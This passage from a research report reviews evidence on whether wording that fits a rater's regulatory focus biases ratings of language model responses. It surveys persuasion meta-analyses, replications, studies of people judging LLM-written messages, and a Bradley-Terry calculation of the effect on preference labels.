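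Pham and Avnet, in *Rethinking Regulatory Engagement Theory* (2009), accept that fit is the theory's best case, and that some studies have found that fit makes bad things seem worse. But they argue that "engagement" covers too much. Sometimes it means attention and sometimes action, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who faints at a threat, for example, has stopped acting, but not from lack of interest. Engagement also closely resembles arousal, which intensifies people's reactions too and carries over from one task to the next. They propose testing whether fit can strengthen a low-arousal reaction, for example by making people want to be more relaxed.

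They also worry about circularity. Someone who gets up at 5 a.m. to finish a project might value it more, but if they had to get up at 2:30, they might go back to sleep and value it less. The theory can describe either outcome as a change in engagement without predicting which will occur. The noise experiment partly addresses this problem, because the researchers decided in advance which participants would oppose the sound, but experimenters can't always do that.

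They propose that fit works differently depending on how much people already care, citing a working paper by Avnet and Laufer about a company that had harmed its customers. Among participants who were highly involved in the subject, fit strengthened both negative and positive reactions, so they assigned more blame and damages to the company and wanted more compensation for the victims. Among less involved participants, fit made reactions to both the company and the victims more favorable.

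Pham and Avnet think inference from feelings can explain both effects of fit. In their account, people who don't much care about a thing ask themselves how they feel about it, while people who do care also ask how strongly they feel. They note that drawing attention to the source of the feeling also removes fit's intensifying effects, as we would expect if people use their feelings as information. If this is right, the form of the rating question may matter. Raters who have to say how much better one answer is than another may consult the strength of their feelings, even if developers later reduce the result to chosen or rejected.

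In a reply, *Exploring the complexities of value creation*, Scholer and Higgins (2009) maintained that engagement is distinct from arousal. But they allowed that mismatch may sometimes increase engagement, because a person can treat it as an obstacle to overcome. Lee made a similar suggestion in a commentary, *The Opposing Forces of Regulatory Nonfit versus Fit*, reasoning that something that "feels wrong" may prompt people to push back against it.

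This concession helps the theory account for the eye-tracking result. Without it, if fit increases engagement and engagement is sustained attention, the matched readers should have been the more attentive ones. But if both fit and mismatch can raise engagement, the theory needs a rule for when each does so, or it predicts very little about any particular answer. Higgins later co-wrote *Are all experiences of fit created equal?* (2013) with Avnet and Laufer. Its subtitle refers to "two paths to persuasion", so he seems to have concluded that a single process is not enough.

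### When the answer is bad

For ratings, the main dispute is whether fit raises all scores or makes high scores higher and low scores lower. Cesario and colleagues' Study 4 and the results for highly involved participants in Avnet and Laufer's work support the second view. Suppose again that fit stretches reactions by a quarter, here measured from a midpoint of 4. A matched answer that deserves 5.0 then scores 5.25 and is wrongly preferred to a mismatched answer that deserves 5.2. A matched answer that deserves 3.0 scores 2.75 and is wrongly ranked below a mismatched answer that deserves 2.8.

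In a dataset with as many bad answers as good ones, these errors could cancel, leaving $\Delta$ near zero even though wording had changed many individual labels. Training on such data might teach a model that matched wording raises ratings when the rest of the answer is good, but it would not teach the model that matched wording always does. This is less worrying, because matched wording would not raise the rating of an answer with poor content.

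Avnet and Laufer's results for less involved participants suggest that people who don't care about a question may give a matched answer a higher rating whatever they think of it. Paid raters may often be this uninvolved, especially when tired. In the Australian climate study, however, fit seemed to help only among readers who cared about the subject. Neither study involved raters, and there is too little evidence on involvement to say which pattern they would follow.

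If matched wording strengthens raters' judgements, as the engagement account holds, it also strengthens mistaken ones. Suppose the vigilant backup answer recommended an unreliable kind of drive. A prevention-focused rater who knew the drive was unreliable would mark the answer down, and the matched wording would make them harsher. A prevention-focused rater who didn't know would think the answer was good, and the same wording would raise its score. If Fridman and colleagues are right that people read mismatched text more carefully, the second rater would have been more likely to notice the mistake in the eager version.

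## Meta-analyses and replications of the effect

The size of the effect varied widely across the persuasion experiments. Matched wording made almost no difference to the Australian adults who read about climate change, while one group of students in Rome rated a candidate nearly two standard deviations higher after the matched version. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The average is usually more reliable than one small study, but any bias in what researchers chose to report will also bias the average.

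### The average across 702 experiments

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis in this area. It pooled 5,251 results from 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Each experiment compared a persuasive message that suited some motive with one that suited it less or not at all. Regulatory focus was only one of the motives, which also included cultural values, political values and people's reasons for volunteering.

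Across all the experiments, the average correlation between receiving a matched message and responding favourably was $r = .20$, with a 95% confidence interval of .18 to .22. An earlier version of the analysis, which Joyal-Desmarais (2020), in *When and How Do Message Matching Interventions Work?*, based on 604 studies, gave about the same figure. When the two groups are the same size, a correlation converts into a difference in standard deviations by the formula

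$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

so .20 means that people who got the matched message responded about 0.4 standard deviations more favourably.

Some of the experiments, like Cesario and colleagues' Study 2, crossed two kinds of reader with two versions of a message. The average effect on attitudes in these experiments was .24, or just under half a standard deviation. Cesario and colleagues' students rated matched articles 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher, which is close to that average.

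### Which average applies to raters

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a separate estimate for regulatory focus. Somebody could calculate one from the researchers' published data and their list of the motives each study used. Until then, the best guide is how the average varies by type of study.

| Type of study | $r$ | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | .20 | 0.40 |
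| Researchers measured the motive | .17 | 0.35 |
| Researchers induced or varied the motive | .22 | 0.44 |
| Gain or loss framing matched to a personal trait | .15 | 0.31 |
| Matched message against one that conflicts with the motive | .30 | 0.62 |
| Matched message against one unrelated to the motive | .19 | 0.39 |
| Matched message against a generic one | .17 | 0.34 |

The figure for measured motives is the natural one to use for a rater's chronic focus. The .22 figure is not a clean estimate for a focus induced by rating guidelines, because it also covers studies that varied the product or behaviour instead of the reader's state of mind. Those studies, like Lee and Aaker's with grape juice, match a message to its topic.

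In the supplement, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate the average for framing matched to a personal trait at .15, with a confidence interval of .10 to .20. This category is the closest to framing fit, but it combines work on regulatory focus, such as *How do we optimize message matching interventions?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2020), with studies that matched framing to cultural values. The definition of a match also differs between the underlying theories. Regulatory focus theory groups avoided losses with losses, as the concern of prevention-focused people, while reinforcement sensitivity theory, which concerns responses to reward and punishment, groups them with gains. A message about avoiding illness could therefore count as matched for a cautious reader in one study and for a reward-seeking reader in another.

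The apparent advantage of inducing a motive is also less certain for framed messages. In a single model fitted to nearly all the studies, framing matched to the context had a larger effect (.22) than framing matched to a personal trait (.15). When the researchers averaged each group separately, the effects were .18 and .17.

The comparison message matters more. The vigilant backup answer addresses a concern that a promotion-focused rater feels less strongly, but it doesn't oppose their hopes. The figure of .30 is therefore too high for the backup pair, and the figures for unrelated and generic messages are more suitable. Even those may be too high, since the separate average for generic comparisons was only .10, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

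Students made up the samples in 64% of the studies. The average effect was .22 among students and .15 among adults recruited online, who are more like the crowdworkers who label model responses. In the 33 online experiments that crossed two kinds of reader with two messages and measured attitudes, the average effect was .16, or about a third of a standard deviation. These experiments had 7,927 participants in total, and their results were unusually consistent.

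Model responses are often longer than advertisements, but there is no good reason to expect the extra length to reduce the effect. The average effect was smaller for messages of 300 words or more (.13) than for those of one or two sentences (.23), but anti-smoking campaigns tended to use long messages and to measure behaviour months later, when any effect of wording had had time to fade. For attitudes alone, the 13 studies with long messages averaged .28.

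A more serious limitation is that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' averages include what people thought of the product or behaviour that a message promoted, but not what they thought of the message itself. Raters of language model outputs score the message, and in Cesario and colleagues' Study 3 fit had no significant effect on ratings of the message. The meta-analysis can't show whether that result is general. It also excluded experiments in which the same person saw both versions, so it contains no side-by-side comparisons.

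Matching wording to the topic probably has a smaller effect than matching it to the reader. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses of health messages that matched gain or loss framing to whether a behaviour prevents or detects illness, a proxy for how risky the behaviour seems. The average effects in those meta-analyses were mostly between .03 and .08. If raters in general prefer loss-framed answers when a question is about a hazard, that preference may be no stronger.

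### How much the effect varies

The confidence interval of .18 to .22 expresses uncertainty about the average effect. A prediction interval shows where the effect in a new experiment is likely to fall, and for all the studies together, it runs from −.38 to .66. At the lower end, people would prefer the mismatched message by about 0.8 standard deviations, and at the upper end, the matched one by almost 1.8. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about a quarter are negative.

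Some of this variation exists because the meta-analysis covers many motives and kinds of message. But about half of the variation in the results was within studies, where researchers had measured several outcomes or compared several groups. In Mannetti and colleagues' second experiment, for example, fit affected only three of the six outcomes. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues express high confidence that the average effect lies between .10 and .30, but only moderate confidence that any given new study would find a positive effect.

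A company could collect ratings in which matched wording raises scores for one task and lowers them for another. This may be because fit strengthens dislike as well as liking, as the engagement account predicts. The meta-analysis doesn't test this explanation, because it includes no measure of how good the messages were.

### Signs of selective reporting

When an effect is real and the studies are large enough to detect it easily, many $p$-values should be far below the usual threshold of .05. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that a large share of the interaction effects had $p$-values between .01 and .05. This can happen when researchers try several analyses and report only the one that gives a significant result, or when journals reject studies without significant results.

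They saw no obvious concentration of this kind in simple comparisons between a matched message and another message. They point out that the interaction is usually the test of the hypothesis in a crossed design, so researchers are under more pressure to make it significant. Framing fit is an interaction, so this problem affects the results relevant to this report.

Small samples make selective reporting more damaging. With 86 participants divided equally, as in Cesario and colleagues' Study 2, matched and mismatched ratings must differ by more than about 0.42 standard deviations for the interaction to be significant. If the true difference were 0.3, such a study would find a significant result less than 30% of the time, and every significant result in the expected direction would overstate the effect. The true effect could therefore be considerably smaller than an estimate of 0.4 to 0.6 from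 a study of this size.

Other checks were less conclusive. Smaller studies tended to have larger effects, but the trend was very slight. The average effect was .21 in journal articles and .15 in dissertations and theses, which students have to write up whatever the results. That difference was not quite significant ($p = .06$). On the other hand, studies that reported their results incompletely had smaller effects. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues conclude that publication bias had little influence on their main findings. That seems fair for the claim that matching helps on average, but it is less reassuring about the size of an interaction.

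### Meta-analyses of regulatory fit

A team led by Grewal (2020) combined 202 studies of regulatory fit from 1998 to 2010 and found significant effects on all seven outcomes it considered. These included evaluations, intentions, fluency, feeling right, confidence and mood.

The effect on mood corrects the small mug experiment that found none. The results for fluency and feeling right are consistent with both the fluency and misattribution accounts, so they don't favour either.

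The team also found that fit had its strongest effects when its source was subtle. This agrees with the experiments in which asking people how right they felt removed the effect. It is another reason to expect a weaker effect in side-by-side comparisons, where the contrast in wording is easier to notice.

*Regulatory fit* (2013), another meta-analysis, separates fit that people experience by acting from fit that they experience by observing. It also distinguishes whether the fit comes from the object being judged or from something unrelated, such as an earlier writing task. The effects on evaluations, intentions and behaviour varied with these distinctions. Since raters read responses instead of pursuing a goal, an average that includes studies of people choosing mugs may not predict their scores well.

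### Gaining from a match or losing from a mismatch

A difference between matched and mismatched messages could mean that the match helps, that the mismatch hurts, or both. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, ran two experiments that included a neutral message, but neither involved regulatory focus.

In Study 1, 689 American adults read about volunteering at a recycling facility. Six versions of the text each mentioned a drawback, such as the social stigma of working with waste, that threatened a particular motive for volunteering. A neutral version mentioned drawbacks in general terms. On a seven-point scale, attitudes averaged 5.52 after the neutral version, 4.67 when the drawback threatened a motive that mattered less to the reader, and 4.23 when it threatened one that mattered more.

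The gap between the neutral version and the others is hard to interpret because some of the drawbacks would put off almost anyone. In one version, for example, current volunteers warned that the supervisor might give inaccurate information about the work. The gap between less important and more important motives, about 0.3 standard deviations, is better evidence because both groups read from the same six versions. The two groups did not read the versions in equal proportions, but when the researchers analysed each motive separately, 32 of 36 comparisons went in the expected direction.

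The researchers preregistered Study 2, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They showed 1,101 American adults an advertisement for a fictional charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. In the liberal version, the charity offered education to people with criminal records. In the conservative version, it set up neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral version, it held meetings with community leaders.

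The regression results can be used to estimate attitudes for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the average participant. The estimates are in standard deviations, with zero as the average attitude in the whole sample.

| Reader | Neutral advertisement | Matching advertisement | Opposing advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.72 |
| Conservative | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.30 |

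These readers rated the matching advertisement no higher than the neutral one, and the opposing advertisement much lower. Only people further from the centre would have rated the matching advertisement noticeably higher than the neutral one. Readers in the middle preferred the neutral advertisement to either of the political ones.

A penalty is easier to find in politics, because opposing values can threaten a reader's identity. The eager backup answer doesn't threaten a cautious rater, so any penalty for it is likely to be much smaller. The versions also described different programmes, and a liberal may have had practical objections to neighbourhood watch groups.

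The distinction still matters for training, even though a penalty for mismatched wording and a bonus for matched wording can produce the same preference label. If the effect is mostly a penalty, plain wording should do about as well as wording tailored to the rater. Training on those labels would then give a model little reward for guessing a rater's focus, and the risk of sycophancy would be lower.

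### The replication record

No preregistered replication of Cesario and colleagues' persuasion experiments appears to have been published, which is a significant gap in the evidence for an effect studied for more than twenty years. Preregistration is rare in the wider field too. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that extremely few studies in their meta-analysis used it, and they recommend it to limit bias.

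In the most substantial preregistered test of fit, Ścigała, Schild and Pfattheicher (2025) ran three studies with 3,150 participants in total and did not reproduce an effect of fit on moral behaviour. Moral behaviour is very different from scoring a text, and fit could affect one without affecting the other. But Higgins and his colleagues present fit as a general influence on how people value things, and a failure to replicate in samples this large makes that generality harder to accept.

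The Australian climate study, which used similar rating questions, comes closest to a replication for ratings of text. Its near-zero result for the whole sample is less of an outlier than it first appears, because Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues report in their supplement an average of only .10, or about 0.2 standard deviations, for crossed experiments on environmental attitudes. The Australian data can't rule out an effect of that size. The favourable results on exercise advice show that recent studies can still find a fit effect, but they don't replace a direct replication of the original experiments.

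### A plausible size for the effect

The best single estimate is that people respond to persuasive messages about 0.3 standard deviations more favourably when the wording suits them. This is roughly the average effect in studies that matched framing to a personal trait, in studies that recruited participants online, and in dissertations and theses. These categories overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

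For ratings of model responses, a range of 0 to 0.3 standard deviations is easier to defend. The upper end applies if the effect carries over in full from persuasive messages to model responses. An effect of zero is a serious possibility, because the large averages leave out ratings of the text itself and the interaction results show signs of selective reporting. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, the rating of a matched response would shift by 0 to 0.3 points, and $\Delta$ would be between 0 and 0.6.

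This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. There is strong evidence that messages suited to people's motives persuade them better on average. The evidence is weaker for regulatory focus in particular, and nobody has tested whether the effect extends to scores for model responses. An effect of half a standard deviation remains possible, especially for users who care about the question they asked, but it would be unwise to assume one without a preregistered study that found it.

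## Studies of people judging text written by language models

No study appears to have measured or induced raters' regulatory focus and then had them score a chatbot's answers in eager and vigilant wording. Nine searches (five of a preprint server, one of the medical database PubMed and three of the wider web) found none, but that is a modest search, and a company could have run such a test without publishing it. The two closest studies recorded readers' regulatory focus and had them rate messages written wholly or partly by a language model, but those messages were meant to persuade people to exercise, not to answer questions.

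### The two nearest tests

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked ChatGPT for two short ads to convince people to exercise more, one for prevention-focused people and one for promotion-focused people. 192 people compared the ads' effectiveness on 11-point scales with one ad at each end. A questionnaire measured each person's chronic focus. Unlike participants in the earlier persuasion experiments, each person saw both texts side by side, as raters often do.

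People slightly preferred the ad that suited them, but the effect was not statistically significant. On average, people whose focus was one standard deviation closer to promotion preferred the promotion ad by 0.12 standard deviations more, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.27. The interval includes both zero and 0.15, the meta-analytic average for the effect of matching a message's framing to a personal trait. With this margin of error, the study would have missed an effect of 0.15 about half the time. The ads came from a version of ChatGPT released in early 2023, and a current model might write more convincingly for either kind of reader.

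In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to rate their regulatory focus every day for four weeks, on a scale from −3 (prevention) to +3 (promotion). The participants also received daily messages about walking more, and rated 941 messages from 1 to 5 for how appropriate, relatable or useful they were. A typical gain-framed message was about having more energy and a better mood after a walk, while a typical loss-framed one was about the higher risk of weight gain and poor sleep from skipping it.

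The estimates are in the direction that framing fit predicts. With each one-point shift in focus toward promotion, ratings of gain-framed messages rise by about 0.07 points relative to loss-framed ones. For two readers at +2 and −2, $\Delta$ is therefore about 0.3 points. But 0.07 is the difference between two coefficients that each have a standard error of about 0.15, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a much larger one.

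The design would have made any effect harder to detect. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 60% of the messages, and the rest were short fixed templates. The researchers told the model each person's focus for the day, and in two of the three conditions that used the model, they also let it choose the type of message. Its instructions associated prevention with loss framing and promotion with gain framing, so mismatched messages were probably rare in those two conditions. The model could also tailor the rest of each message to the person.

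A clearer result was that participants rated gain-framed messages about half a point higher than loss-framed ones after statistical adjustment, but a shared preference of this kind cancels out of $\Delta$.

Neither study is precise enough to change the range of 0 to 0.3 standard deviations suggested earlier.

### Messages tailored to personality

Matz and colleagues found stronger effects for other traits. They had a model write iPhone ads for people at either end of four personality dimensions, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" versus "reserved and quiet". Among 471 people in Study 1b, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion each predicted a preference for the matching ad (standardised effects between 0.16 and 0.29), but agreeableness did not.

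The researchers told some of these participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably weakened the effect. In the mug experiments, by contrast, asking people how right they felt eliminated the effect of fit. Unlike the disclosures, that question required people to examine their own feelings. Raters always know that they are judging a model's output, but the ad results suggest that this knowledge alone wouldn't protect them from this bias.

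The preregistered Study 3c tested whether the effect depends on seeing contrasting messages. Each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one speech on climate action. They rated matched messages as more effective, by 0.25 and 0.23 in standardised terms, but matching did not detectably change two measures closer to behaviour: how much they would pay for the phone and how much they would donate to the politician. The Australian climate study similarly found an effect on ratings but not on charity donations.

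These experiments give little evidence about the effect of wording on its own, because the model changed the arguments too. The speech aimed at people who value fairness discussed the effects of climate change on low-income communities and people of colour. The one aimed at people who value loyalty was about protecting the places and people they love. As in the ransomware example, people may prefer one speech because of its content.

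Studies of whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive have produced mixed results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, in which participants found real political ads more persuasive when the ads' appeal matched their own openness to experience. People wrote those ads, and a language model only scored them for openness. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stand by their finding that using a model to tailor political messages to readers' demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. They tested one model with one prompting method, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage. The literature review in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) concludes that personalisation often increases persuasiveness, and cites Hackenburg and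 Margetts's experiment as the exception.

Tailoring and framing fit can both work only if different groups respond differently to the same text, an assumption that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes as disputed. The demographic result is weak evidence against framing fit, though, because age or sex may be a poor guide to whether a person worries more about missing a gain or suffering a loss.

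### Raters' traits and the answers they prefer

In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 students work with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 on four tasks, including analysing data and improving an email. The students didn't know which model they were using. A questionnaire had sorted them into four temperaments, and they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5 after each task.

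| Temperament | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationals (analytical, strategic) | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Idealists (imaginative, values-driven) | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| All 32 students | 3.87 | 3.85 |

These two groups had opposite preferences, but the overall averages are almost identical, much as in the invented backup example. The same calculation as for $\Delta$, with temperament in place of focus and model in place of wording, gives 1.4 points. This would be very large if it were reliable, but each average for a temperament and model comes from only four students. If one of the four had given 5s instead of 3s, the average would have risen by half a point.

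The students also judged different content, because each held a separate conversation. In the data analysis task, those who wrote shorter prompts were more likely to get correct answers. If temperament affects how people write prompts, some groups may have received better help from one model and rated it higher for that reason. One Rational complained about substance, saying that Claude was hard to rely on for anything that required precision.

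Experience with chatbots, as well as temperament, may affect which style people prefer. *Substance over Style* (2025), a study of health-coaching agents, reports that 29% of people with moderate or extensive chatbot experience ranked a directive agent first, while none of the less experienced people did. Professional raters see far more model output than most users, so their experience, rather than their regulatory focus, could lead them to reward a brisker manner than users want.

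Regulatory focus can affect how people respond to a chatbot for reasons other than fit. *Chatbot Advertising As a Double-Edged Sword* describes two experiments in which promotion-focused consumers responded more favourably to highly personalised chatbot ads than prevention-focused consumers did. The promotion-focused group paid more attention to the benefits of disclosing personal information, and the prevention-focused group to the risks. If an eager backup answer also mentioned the user's job and the photos they had uploaded last week, prevention-focused raters might mark it down because they found it intrusive, and the result would look like framing fit.

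*PACIFIC* (2026) adds personality scores to a set of 1,000 synthetic preferences and questions. This may help in building personalised systems, but synthetic preferences can't solve the problem of small samples because no actual rater held them.

### Wording that changes judged quality for everyone

There is better evidence that wording can affect judgements of quality in general. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to produce answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. This matters for framing fit because accuracy is supposed to be one of the less subjective parts of a rating, yet we can't assume that guidelines about correctness prevent phrasing from influencing raters.

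Later results are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Song and colleagues' participants rated the model's personalised messages about a point higher than the templates on the five-point scale. The personalised messages were also longer and more detailed, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones. Because those explanations differed in content, the result shows that people can be misled by a well-made argument, which is a broader problem than wording.

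The wording of the question may also affect raters' judgments. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) finds that reward models, when scoring individual words, are more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones, depending on how the prompt is framed. The paper suggests this may be partly because people are asked which response is better and never which is worse. In terms of regulatory focus theory, looking for the better answer resembles an eager search for hits, while looking for the worse one resembles a vigilant search for errors, so the usual question might nudge raters toward a promotion focus. This is speculative, since the experiments tested reward models, not the people who supplied the labels.

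### Raters who disagree with themselves

Wording can affect ratings more if raters' judgements are unsettled. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored similar items very differently. In PRISM, a dataset of model responses rated on a 100-point scale, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of similar prompt pairs. The average gap in those pairs was 34 points.

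The corresponding figure for PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, was 100%, but this overstates the problem. There were only 14 pairs, each probably rated by many people, so a pair may have counted even if only one person's scores diverged. The researchers also used a looser standard of similarity. When they examined seven pairs closely, they judged that four differed in how harmful they were, so some of the gaps in scores were justified. The raters were also scoring how harmful a prompt was, not how good a response was.

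Ghafouri and colleagues sorted annotation responses into four kinds. They applied this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave the same prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but gives a score anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
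| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

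The proportions describe these inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that only 2% of all preference labels are genuine. The researchers assigned the categories based on the content, and some assignments are debatable. For example, a rater who scored the neutral reply about Kanye at 87 and later at 54 may have been constructing a preference, or may have been more careful the second time.

None of this shows framing fit. The 44 PRISM cases involve identical text, so wording can't explain the difference in scores. PluriHarms includes reworded requests, and for the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person scored one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0. But both requests were for the same dangerous instructions, and neither wording was more eager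 or more vigilant in any obvious way. The analysis also didn't relate the direction of the changes to the raters' regulatory focus. If raters' scores vary at random, $\Delta$ stays at zero on average and becomes harder to estimate.

A stable effect of framing fit could be mistaken for a genuine preference. A rater with a chronic prevention focus might give the vigilant answer about backups 80 and the eager one 70 every time, so repeating either answer would reveal no inconsistency. Only someone who noticed that both answers gave the same advice would suspect that the wording caused the ten-point difference.

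Ghafouri and colleagues also report that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent annotators were. This makes it hard to screen out unreliable raters in advance. The result doesn't show whether traits affect which wording a rater prefers, because two people can be equally consistent and have opposite tastes.

### Gain and loss framing in models' advice

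Framing fit could affect ordinary feedback only if models' answers vary in framing without anyone arranging it, and a study from October 2026 suggests that they do. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They stated the odds either as a gain, such as an 80% chance of success, or as a loss, such as a 20% chance of not succeeding. Each model recommended for or against the action, or said that it was uncertain.

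The recommendation changed with the framing in 32% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in fewer than 1%. Most often, a model that was uncertain after the gain version advised against the action after the loss version. Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, the recommendation changed 7% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 34% of the time when the framing differed. The share of recommendations that changed with the framing ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may behave differently.

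Three annotators then rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or framing had produced them. On five-point scales, responses to the loss prompts averaged 3.51 for how risky they made the action seem, against 3.24 for the gain prompts. They were also rated more directive, at 3.55 against 3.23, but not detectably more certain. The annotators agreed only moderately, and they weren't asked which response was better. The study therefore shows that people can perceive a difference in how the advice comes across, but not whether they would rate either kind of response as better.

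It does suggest how answers could match a person's focus without any attempt to please them. A person who is worried about an operation may ask about the chance that it will fail, and the answer may then discuss risk more. If that person also rates the answer, the vigilant wording probably matches the rater's prevention focus. Even if such answers got high ratings, an analyst couldn't attribute the ratings to fit, because the advice often changed along with the framing. The worried person may have liked being told not to have the operation, or may have preferred a more directive answer.

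When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state both probabilities, the recommendation changed in only 7% of cases. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from how users describe their situation, so their wording could be a source of matches in feedback data.

### Conversations that change the rater

A rater's orientation may change while they use a model. In the preregistered study *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and others read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the same models. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and did not mention any values in the instructions.

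Immediately afterwards, people who had talked with a model gave more priority to personal values, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from self-enhancement values. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

Rahman and colleagues did not set out to change regulatory focus, which is distinct from values. Self-enhancement seems closer to promotion than to prevention, so a conversation might also move someone toward a promotion focus, but that is a guess. If it did, a questionnaire completed before a rating session would be a poor guide to the rater's focus when they gave a score. The problem would be greater for people who rate their own conversations than for those who compare prepared answers.

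## What the effect would do to preference labels and a reward model, by calculation

Even without direct measurements, we can calculate how framing fit of a given size would change preference labels by adding a term for the rater to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### A choice formula with a term for fit

Suppose rater $i$ compares responses $A$ and $B$, and chooses $A$ with probability $P_i$. With a term for fit, the formula becomes

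$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,f_i\,(w_A - w_B)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing $A$. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and positive log-odds mean the rater is more likely to choose $A$ than $B$. On the right, $q$ is a response's quality, meaning everything about it that all raters value alike. Without the second term, the equation is the Bradley–Terry formula with quality as the reward.

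In the second term, $f_i$ is the rater's focus (+1 for promotion, −1 for prevention), $w$ is the response's framing (+½ for eager, −½ for vigilant), and $b$ is the strength of framing fit. Because the two backup answers have equal quality, the log-odds of choosing the eager one are $b$ for a promotion-focused rater and $-b$ for a prevention-focused rater. The difference, $2b$, is the counterpart of $\Delta$ for choices.

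The formula simplifies by giving each rater one focus or the other. Most people lean towards one only to some degree, so a more realistic $f_i$ would take values in between. The formula also gives good and bad answers the same bonus for fit, which the original misattribution account predicts but the engagement account doesn't.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) set a precedent for including wording in a choice formula. It added terms for length and formatting to the formula for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models. With these terms, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.031 for lists.

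Those terms are the same for every voter, so they capture shared tastes, not fit. A later analysis of the same site, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This makes a shared taste for eager wording plausible, although cheerfulness is different from eager framing and the cheerful answers may also have been better. An analyst would need a separate term for that taste, $a(w_A - w_B)$, which doesn't depend on the rater's focus. The examples below set $a$ to zero.

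### How often the matched response would win

In the meta-analysis of message matching, the average correlation in studies that measured people's motives was .17, or $d \approx 0.35$. To get from ratings to choices, we need what *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random rating from one group exceeds a random rating from another. For normally distributed ratings with equal spread, it is

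$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the difference between two independent ratings varies more than either rating does.

The following figures are illustrative. They assume that the two responses are equally good, that rating errors are independent and normally distributed, and that a rater chooses the response they would have rated higher.

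| Difference in ratings, $d$ | Matched response wins | Fit coefficient, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 56% | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 58% | 0.34 |
| 0.35 ($r = .17$) | 60% | 0.39 |
| 0.63 ($r = .30$) | 67% | 0.72 |

The 60% figure is a high estimate for model responses because 0.35 is slightly above the plausible range of 0 to 0.3 suggested earlier. The estimate in the bottom row is even higher because it uses the average for messages that conflict with the reader's motives.

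Assuming independent ratings may understate the effect when one rater judges both responses, because the rater's general leniency cancels out of the comparison. If a rater's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, a $d$ of 0.35 would make the matched response win about 63% of the time instead of 60%, unless seeing the answers side by side reduced $d$.

A fit coefficient of 0.39 would cancel a quality advantage of the same size. Without framing fit, that advantage would make the better response win 60% of the time. If the better response is also the mismatched one, it would win only 50% of the time. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of one point, matched wording can therefore make up for content that is about a third of a point worse.

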